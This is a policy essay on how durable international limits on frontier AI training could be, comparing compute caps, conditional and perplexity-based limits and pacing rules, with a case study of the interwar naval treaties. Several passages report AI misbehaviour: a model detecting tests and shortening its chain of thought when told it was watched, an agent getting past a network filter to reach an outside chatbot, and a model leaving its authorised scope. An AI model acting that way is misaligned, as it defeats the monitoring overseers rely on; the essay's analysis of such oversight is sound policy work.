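In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. It is the most detailed recent argument that a limit could last. Three of the other researchers, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in an opinion article published in English in the Indian newspaper Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They conclude that a worldwide pause in frontier training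 is feasible and could last "a decade or more".

The plan relies on the difference between training a model and running it, called inference. Today's AI chips can do both. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Some of these would be hardwired, with one approved model's weights built permanently into the chip. Hardwired chips already exist, but few people buy them because new models replace old ones so quickly, which a pause would prevent.

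Governments would register the existing chips, check that nobody was using them to train frontier models, and retire them as the new ones arrived. People could keep using AI models throughout. The plan also allows internationally governed research sites, where scientists could use the older kind of chip for declared work.

The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. A few countries supply the refined rare earths, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. Fithian says that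 China has come closest but still needs parts from abroad.

Cheating would also require many chips. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He thinks it would be very hard to do this while pretending to use the chips for something else. Krueger adds that governments could locate more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. If there were 20 million chips, each as fast as an H100, the missing 0.1 percent would be 20,000 chips, which would need about 19 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

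Fithian's estimate also suggests that a cap of 10^27 operations may already be binding. At the speed of an H100, 100,000 chips running for four to six months would perform about 1 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations, and newer chips would perform more. This is a rough calculation based on an informal remark.

The claim that a pause could last a decade comes with conditions. Fithian and Holliday assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check that the other has paused. Governments would need a nearly complete census of chips and strict monitoring of the factories that make them. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede in Mint that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to sustain cooperation. They also warn that the owners of existing frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. Holliday thinks political will may be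 the hardest part.

Inference-only chips would also have to be developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. It says people could probably use some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. Designers would have to make the new chips deliberately bad at training, and others would work hard to get around the restrictions.

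Even so, the plan deals with a problem that undermines most other pauses, which is that a country can catch up in secret faster as its stock of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries that stop advancing their AI but keep adding chips. The country behind starts about six months back and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the leader stopped. By 24 months into the agreement, it would need 5.74 months. The leader then has less time to respond to cheating, so it needs more intensive inspections to deter it. Once the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth.

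In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both countries commit to extra safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. The payoffs and growth rates are assumptions, so these figures do not predict how long a real pause would last. But the mechanism is plausible, and it shows why stopping chip production matters. Without new training chips, the time needed to catch up would shrink mainly because training methods improve, and Eichengreen and his co-authors say the length of the pause depends on that improvement.

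A high cap is less likely to hold without controls on chips. Developers keep buying chips while their training is still below the cap, so a government that decides to cheat already has the hardware. The trailing country can also catch up lawfully by training at the cap. In Gan's model, a rival that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between countries with equally capable AI, the agreement holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

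The hardwired pause would also slow down a government that decided to resume training, because it would need new chips. The delay would depend on the country. The same factories could presumably go back to making training chips, and most of the companies involved are in countries traditionally allied with the United States, so China might fear that the United States could restart much sooner.

### Why some advocates want a lower limit

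The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Andrea Miotti are among the strongest supporters of limits on training, but neither has relied on a high cap alone. The institute's Scher and his co-authors combine a low cap with a ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer, since better methods would otherwise undermine the cap. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with others, accepts a high cap but adds a ban on superintelligence intended to last 20 years.

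Their main reason is uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous system would take. This is a concern about safety, because a cap could stay in force for decades while developers built something dangerous under it. But the uncertainty also affects whether the cap would last. If a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP caused a disaster, governments would have little reason to defend a cap of 10^27 and would probably replace it with a lower one.

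The essay *AI breakout time* argues more directly against a high cap. Existing models help researchers build their successors, so each step towards dangerous capabilities takes less time than the one before. If governments set the cap higher, a violator needs less time to make the same further advance. Each government then has less warning and more reason to suspect that its rival is about to cheat.

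A government can sign a high cap without being willing to sacrifice anything, but signing a low limit shows some willingness because the limit restricts training from the first day. If both kinds of agreement existed, the low limit would probably have more committed members, although it would also put more pressure on them.

A high cap would in some ways be easier to maintain than a lower one. Secret training runs large enough to break it are harder to hide, so governments would find it easier to trust each other to comply. Developers could also keep improving their methods and selling better models after they reach the cap. That makes a high cap less effective at stopping dangerous AI, but it would relieve some of the pressure to raise it.

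## The case for a limit that is meant to move

A government may have a good reason to ask for a higher cap. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to monitor models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, so the danger that justified the cap has shrunk. If the treaty contains only a number, the other parties can't easily tell whether the government is acting on this finding or is just impatient. They can either refuse a sensible change or agree to it and teach developers that the number is negotiable.

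A conditional limit is meant to avoid this choice by stating in advance what has to happen before it rises. It might hold training at 10^27 FLOP until developers can show that they can detect deception in their largest models, and then allow 10^28. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal along these lines. Both proposed rules for companies rather than a treaty, and wanted to measure something other than compute.

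### Why conditions could relieve the pressure

Consider again two governments that value the existing cap at 10 a year and a higher one at 12, in arbitrary units. Let next year's payoffs count for 0.95 as much as this year's. If the cap is permanent, raising it now gains each government 2 a year forever, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.95), or 40, today. If it will rise anyway after k years, because researchers will have met the conditions by then, raising it now gains only

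2(1 − 0.95^k)/(1 − 0.95).

For three years, that comes to 5.7. Suppose each government would lose 10 by openly overriding the treaty, through lost trust abroad or anger at home. They would override a permanent cap, but they would accept a conditional one if they expected the conditions to be met within five years. If they expected to wait six years or more, they would override the conditional cap too. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the argument depends on the parties believing that someone will meet the conditions fairly soon.

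A conditional limit also gives developers a selfish reason to do safety research, because learning to monitor larger models brings a company closer to being allowed to train them. Under a permanent cap, the company would gain little from that work because it still couldn't train larger models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a limit does the most good when it makes developers wait at a point where they have something to study, and a cap set years earlier would do that only by luck.

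Amodei calls his approach "pacing the frontier", a phrase from an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. By that definition, a compute cap is at best an indirect way to pace the frontier.

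### A limit based on how well models predict

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a different measure on 22 November. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol) and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its log-perplexity is

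L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

OpenAI published log-perplexities on a collection of its internal code kept for testing. The perplexities below are calculated from these, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

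| Models | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below about 2.2 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | unknown |

Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Tests of particular skills go out of date as models master them, but OpenAI has used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, since its early models. He expects perplexity to remain informative however much of the research AI takes over.

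He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and also agree on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. They would then set further limits in the same way. His example of such an achievement is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He doesn't specify the first limit or say how good the new monitoring would have to be.

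Developers would probably reach such a limit quickly. Pachocki describes a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 that began solving open problems in mathematics one after another, and he expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70. He thinks AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably wouldn't keep up. A limit at 0.70 would therefore leave developers little of the room to grow that makes a high compute cap easy to sign.

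On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as human abilities grew. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models, which has become harder as models have become more capable. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not say who would judge whether a developer had met the conditions. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, notes that their plan relies on standards agreed among companies and gives government no specific role.

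Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP because it also falls when developers find more efficient ways to train. An employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed it for this reason. But perplexity doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which made them far more capable. If governments had set a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, it would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2.

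Pachocki concedes this weakness and some others. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Some text is also impossible to predict, which sets a floor on perplexity, and nobody knows how high that floor is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

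If the score were used as a limit, a company that wanted permission for a larger run would also have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it was, and it could do so by choosing unfamiliar test data. A shared limit would need a shared test and someone outside the companies to run it.

### Blocking models and making them wait

Amodei published his second essay on pacing the same day as Altman and Brockman's. Amodei wants a federal law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit and the pacing rule would restrict progress most directly.

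The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that an agency could lengthen. During that time, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of improvement a year but wouldn't limit the size of each round. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

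Under the pacing rule, an agency would set capability thresholds and specify the safety measures each one requires. It could then block a company from training or using a model that passed a threshold without those measures. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on compute and gives no values for the thresholds. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, describes his preference the same way.

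Anthropic's June proposal is consistent with that preference. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wanted rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. The compute figure would only trigger duties. The government would review the criteria every year and eventually replace that figure with a measure of capability.

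In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) distinguishes three tools for pacing AI development. Input limits restrict resources such as compute, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before going further, and speed limits restrict how much progress is allowed in a given time. A compute cap is an input limit, while Pachocki's thresholds and Amodei's pacing rule are safety gates. Leicht would use all three tools in sequence. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily.

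Leicht also separates pacing from safety standards. Slower progress can help even if nobody checks whether a particular model is safe, because it gives legislators and the people who defend computer networks time to catch up. A gate works only if someone can judge safety, but an inspector with good access to the company can enforce a speed limit, such as a waiting period, by checking dates.

He expects frightened politicians to act even if nobody has prepared a good method. In that case, he thinks they may shut down a laboratory or two, or forbid the release of new models. The alternative to a conditional limit might therefore be something cruder than a fixed cap.

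### What developers did when their own limits cost something

Developers have already set themselves limits of this kind by promising to stop or wait until their safeguards were good enough. In each case below, the company that set the limit also decided when it ended.

| Limit | Set and judged by | How long it lasted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate | Anthropic | until Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | the published policy |
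| Training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest planned run | OpenAI's announcements, and tests of the model by outsiders |
| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | no length given in OpenAI's November essays | OpenAI's announcements |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | no end date announced | whether the model was on sale |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's statements, including one to investors |

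Anthropic's pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it writes for itself. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge and made any pause depend on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI's revised safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. These changes made each company's caution depend on its rivals as well as on the danger of its own models. They are the clearest evidence that developers will rewrite a condition when meeting it becomes burdensome.

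The pauses are evidence on the other side. In August, OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking and stopped some of its training to tighten security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates. The company gave up valuable time though no law required it to.

But the way that pause ended is less reassuring. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote a much shorter one. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Less than three months later, Altman and Brockman proposed making the first threshold depend on monitoring, where Astra had done badly.

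OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they had made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. They did not say what safeguards allowed training to resume.

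OpenAI's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra has less bearing on a training cap. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI dropped it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. ChinaTalk distinguishes holding back a release from slowing development, since the laboratory can keep building more capable models. By the end of November, OpenAI had published scores for GPT-6.2 and for an even stronger internal model.

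Anthropic's delay affected training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay, and he is prepared to extend it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

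Outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate delay from a project that is running late. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives Anthropic's account some independent support, reporting that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements to investors, so a prospectus is better evidence than an essay. But the disclosure doesn't show that the company finished the safety work or that the work was enough.

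Anthropic has also adopted its own waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He admits that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants in law, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much less a developer will accept when acting alone.

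The delay is small compared with the speed of Anthropic's progress. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its own AI was doing more of the research. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

### Who decides that the conditions have been met

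If the companies or governments that a limit restrains also judge whether its conditions have been met, they can raise it whenever they want. In the earlier example, each government faced a penalty of 10 for openly overriding the treaty. Announcing that developers have met the conditions would bring a smaller penalty, because it looks like compliance. If that penalty is only 3, both governments will make the announcement early whenever they would otherwise have to wait two years or more. The limit then holds only if it was due to rise in less than two years anyway. A fixed cap is safer in this respect, because governments have to change the number in public to get around it.

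Supporters of conditional limits reply that someone else could do the judging. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In November he also proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and giving the government power to block a model. With that power, the government could have kept Astra off the market until the testers had an answer.

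Access has been a problem so far. Mowshowitz, reviewing the November essay, writes that evaluators haven't received everything the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. According to Freedom Bunker, when METR published its findings on Anthropic, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Evaluators who have seen that evidence may be able to judge a company well, but other companies and foreign governments would have to trust their judgment.

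There is also reason to doubt that developers would support a strong judge once a bill was before Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who agrees with much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei now says he wants a stronger law, but Bullock predicts that the company will oppose one.

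Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, raise a more serious difficulty, arguing that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. If so, even an honest judge with full access could get the answer wrong, and companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

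When nobody knows whether a model is safe, training can go ahead if an agency must first find the model dangerous, but the limit stays in place if the developer must first show that its safeguards work. Altman and Brockman put the burden of proof on developers, at least in principle, and Amodei's pacing rule also requires safeguards before a model may pass a threshold. But if a strict judge were never convinced, the conditional limit would become permanent, and the parties would again have a strong reason to override it.

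A condition can be much easier to check if it doesn't concern the models. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Anyone could see whether Congress had passed those rules, but passing them would not necessarily make the next model safe.

In a treaty between the United States and China, both governments would have to accept whoever judges whether developers are ready for larger models. Beijing would hardly accept an American agency's finding that American developers were ready, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one. An international body might satisfy both, but it would need access to the models to judge how well people could monitor them. Inspectors enforcing a fixed FLOP cap would mainly need to know which chips ran, for how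 long and on what. Rivals could agree to that much inspection and still refuse to show each other how their best models work.

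## Japan's renunciation of the naval treaties in 1934

Between 1922 and 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan kept their navies within fixed limits, although they were rivals and had no inspectors to check each other's ships. The limits ended because Japan gave lawful notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and then refused to sign a replacement treaty.

There are three common explanations for Japan's renunciation of the treaties. The first is that Japan had built nearly all the ships it was allowed and wanted more. The second is that it resented having a smaller quota than Britain and the United States. The third is that Japanese politics had changed, so the people who had accepted the treaties no longer made the decisions. Which explanation is right matters for a compute cap, because countries would also reach that limit, but it would be the same for all of them.

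### What the treaties allowed

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty in Washington in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The three largest navies, those of the United States, the British Empire and Japan, had limits in the ratio 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches.

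Unlike a high compute cap, these limits restricted the parties from the first day. Governments had to scrap ships and abandon half-built ones, and with a few exceptions they could not start new capital ships for ten years. To partly compensate Japan for its smaller quota, the parties agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet sailing to fight Japan would therefore have had no strong base nearby.

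The Washington treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the navies competed in those. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*, a publisher's summary of a naval history, singles out France and Japan as taking advantage of this gap. The United States, Britain and Japan closed it in April 1930 with a second treaty, signed in London (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The table shows the limits in tons.

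| Type of ship | Treaty | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
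| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The Washington treaty was to last until the end of 1936 and then continue indefinitely, unless a party gave two years' notice. One country's notice would end it for all five. A government that wanted to be free of it as early as possible had to give notice by the end of 1934.

The London limits were due to expire at the end of 1936, and the parties had promised to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement. Japan could therefore escape the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines just by refusing to agree to new ones.

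The parties could also change both treaties while they were in force. Any party to the Washington treaty could call a conference if its security had worsened, though every party had to consent to any amendment. The London treaty let a party exceed its quotas if a country outside the agreement built threatening ships, and the other two parties could then expand in proportion. Neither provision helped a party that was unhappy with its share.

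### The dispute in Tokyo in 1930

Japanese naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the strength of the defender. If Japan had 70 percent of the American tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, slightly too small to attack with confidence. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times as large, and the planners thought Japan would be unable to defend itself.

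In November 1929, the cabinet of Prime Minister Hamaguchi resolved to demand 70 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, and 70 percent in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. It also wanted to keep Japan's 78,000 tons of submarines. The Americans objected, and the two sides compromised. Japan's combined quota came to 69.8 percent of the American one, but Japan accepted less than 70 percent in heavy cruisers and a third less submarine tonnage than it had asked for.

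The compromise made the heavy cruiser ratio easier for Japan to accept by delaying it. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers but agreed to complete only 15 by 1935 and one more in each of 1936, 1937 and 1938. Japan would therefore have 72 percent of the American tonnage in 1935, and would not fall to 60 percent until two years after the treaty expired.

That didn't satisfy Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval general staff, who tried to persuade the Emperor to block the treaty. His supporters argued that the cabinet had usurped the Emperor's command of the armed forces by overruling its chief naval adviser. The main opposition party and right-wing groups made the same accusation. But the public and senior statesmen supported Hamaguchi, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. A nationalist shot him the following month, and he died in 1931.

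The treaty's opponents had lost the vote, but they then took over the navy. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes how officers who had supported the treaty had to retire early in 1933. New regulations also made the chief of the naval staff responsible for the size and composition of the fleet, so a cabinet could no longer overrule the navy as Hamaguchi's had done.

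### The ships the Americans had not built

The treaty ratios set how much each country was allowed to build relative to the others. Through the 1920s and early 1930s, the United States built much less than it was allowed, while Japan built almost its full quota. Hall reports that at the end of 1933 Japan was 600 tons below its London limit and the United States was 157,280 tons below its own.

Subtracting those shortfalls from the quotas for cruisers, destroyers and submarines leaves the United States with about 369,000 tons and Japan with about 366,000. Japan therefore had close to 100 percent of the American tonnage in these ships, though it had agreed to 70 percent. This rough calculation leaves out battleships and aircraft carriers, but it is consistent with Hall's judgement that Japan had reached effective parity just by building what the treaties allowed.

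At that point the United States was still below its treaty quota, while Japan's quota was limiting the size of its fleet. Japanese politicians could tolerate the unequal quotas more easily while the United States left its higher one unfilled.

President Roosevelt began building the US navy up to its treaty limits. In 1933, his administration paid for 32 warships out of a public works programme, and he presented the shipbuilding to the public as a way to create jobs. In March 1934, he signed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised 102 ships and 1,184 aircraft. This was enough to bring the navy up to treaty strength by 1942, though Congress still had to provide the money.

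None of this broke a treaty. But as the new ships entered service, Japan would fall from near parity to the ratio it had agreed to, and it had no unused tonnage with which to respond. Japanese nationalists also noticed the Navy Secretary's statement that the fleet should be strong enough to protect all American possessions overseas. They pointed out that a fleet strong enough to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan.

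Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934) that Japan had based its naval policy on the belief that the United States would never build up to its limit. The thrift of earlier American governments, the Depression and the strength of American pacifism had all encouraged that belief, which Grew thought the building programme had upset.

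Still, American shipbuilding didn't create Japan's demand for change, because the demand came first. At a disarmament conference in Geneva in December 1932, before Roosevelt took office, Japan asked for about 73 percent of the American strength in battleships, 83 percent in heavy cruisers and equality in everything else. During 1933, as the first American orders went out, its admirals began demanding equality in everything. One of them told the American naval attaché that Japan would ask for parity at the 1935 conference and leave if refused.

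### The proposal for a common upper limit

The British wanted more ships too. American delegates who came to London in June 1934 to prepare for the conference suggested cutting all navies by a fifth. The British replied that they needed 70 cruisers, up from the 50 they had accepted in 1930, and might need another 50,000 tons of destroyers. They now had to plan for both Japan and Germany.

The American delegates were shocked and wouldn't discuss the British figures. Hall finds a clear logic in this, since agreeing that Britain had good reasons for a larger fleet would have made it harder to tell Japan that the quotas could not change. American officials were also confident of winning a building race. They would rather let the treaties end, with Japan taking the blame, than accept weaker ones. The head of the State Department's Far Eastern division wrote that the government could view the cancellation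 of the conference "with equanimity".

In Tokyo, every naval officer ranked captain or above signed a petition in June to end the Washington treaty. A Japanese captain on his way to Washington and London told the Americans in July that delegates who agreed to the existing ratio could not return to Japan to live. The government set its policy by early September, more than a month before the Japanese delegates arrived in London.

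Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all navies, set by Britain and the United States as the powers with the largest fleets. Each country could build up to it, but the Japanese delegates said smaller powers would build only what they needed. Japan also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it called "offensive". It classed submarines as defensive and wanted up to 120,000 tons of them if the battleships stayed.

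As a compromise, the British offered to recognise Japan's equal status if each country separately declared a building programme and Japan's programme roughly preserved the old ratio. Ambassador Matsudaira answered that his government could not accept "nominal equality" together with an obligation to stay inferior. He added that he personally believed Japan would choose not to build an equal fleet once it had the right to do so.

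British ministers then devised a "sloping line", a limit that would change over time. Japan would stay near the existing ratio until 1942 and then catch up with Britain much more quickly. Neville Chamberlain, who ran the Treasury, hoped this would give Britain six years to build an air force and army against Germany. The Japanese delegates discussed the details but stressed that they had no instructions to agree to anything. They could also see that the Americans would never consent to a higher ratio, even after 1942.

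The sloping line is an early example of a ceiling designed to rise on a schedule. It failed to keep Japan in the treaties, but it was a poor test of such ceilings because the Japanese government had already decided to leave and the British hid the plan from the Americans, whose consent it needed.

### Notice, walkout and expiry

The Japanese ambassador in Washington announced in a speech that Japan would give notice to end the treaty whatever happened at the London talks, according to *No Ratios*, a November 1934 newspaper article reproduced by Papers Past. The three delegations closed the talks on 19 December. Japan gave notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline for doing so if the treaty was to end in 1936. The UK Parliament treaty record lists the notice as a denunciation effective 31 December 1936.

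Hull (1934), the American Secretary of State, conceded in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty. But he objected to the principle behind the Japanese proposal, arguing that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which equal armaments would not provide.

Foreign observers thought the drawbacks of leaving the treaties might change Japanese minds. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) pointed out that the United States would be free to fortify its Pacific islands and could build air bases within range of Japan. Grew noted that the army and navy already took about 47 percent of the Japanese budget and that the national debt nearly equaled a year's national income. He predicted that Japan would avoid a naval race and propose a compromise once it saw that the Americans were serious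 about building.

Grew was wrong about that. At the conference, Japan again asked for a common upper limit, the other powers again refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936. A Japanese spokesman quoted in the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936) called the ratio unfair and said American building up to the treaty limits caused uneasiness in Japan. He also said Japan wouldn't start a race unless others did. Both treaties' fleet limits ended on 31 December 1936.

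### Ships heavier than declared

Governments also broke the limits in secret while the treaties were in force. The limits applied to a ship's standard displacement, its weight when fully equipped but without fuel or spare water for its boilers. Each government reported this figure for its own new ships, along with their length, width and depth in the water, and nobody had a right to inspect the ships.

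Several navies built ships that were heavier than declared, sometimes because designers misjudged the weight and sometimes on purpose. Japan's Myōkō-class heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by roughly a tenth, and its Mogami class was much heavier than the 8,500 tons it declared. In October 1934, Italy laid down two battleships, supposedly of 35,000 tons each, that displaced more than 40,000 tons when finished.

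The extra weight made individual ships stronger but had little effect on the overall balance. If each of the 12 heavy cruisers allowed to Japan had been 1,500 tons overweight, the hidden total would have been 18,000 tons, about a ninth of the tonnage the United States was still entitled to build at the end of 1933. According to Hall, the treaties ended in a quarrel over the ratios. Governments could misreport a few thousand tons without anyone leaving the treaties, but Japan left openly when it wanted a much larger fleet.

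### A limit that could rise

Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March 1936. It did not limit total tonnage, so it did not require any country to have a smaller fleet than another. The text, given in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, still limited battleships to 35,000 tons and required the parties to tell each other their building plans at least four months before starting work on a ship.

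Because Japan could build anything once the old limits expired at the end of the year, the three governments included ways to respond in their treaty. They lowered the maximum caliber of battleship guns to 14 inches, provided that all the countries in the Washington treaty agreed by April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit returned to 16 inches.

The treaty also contained what became known as the escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship above the limits, any party could announce that it needed to exceed them too, stating by how much and why. The parties would then consult and try to keep the excess as small as possible. After three months, each could depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

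The three governments used the clause in 1938. Early that year, they asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to say. They assumed it was, and in June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had in fact started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

The clause let the parties agree on a new limit within months and stay in the treaty. But the new limit was 29 percent higher, an increase caused by Japan, which had not signed the treaty. Even the higher limit was far below what Japan was building.

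### Which explanation fits best

The limits on Japan's smaller ships had begun to constrain its navy by the end of 1933, and Japan hardened its demand for full equality around the same time. But its battleship quota had constrained it since 1922, and it had stayed in that treaty for twelve years. Britain had also come to want more ships than it was allowed, and it asked for higher quotas while trying to keep Japan in the system. A limit that constrains a government gives it a reason to seek a change, but it may still prefer a revised treaty to none.

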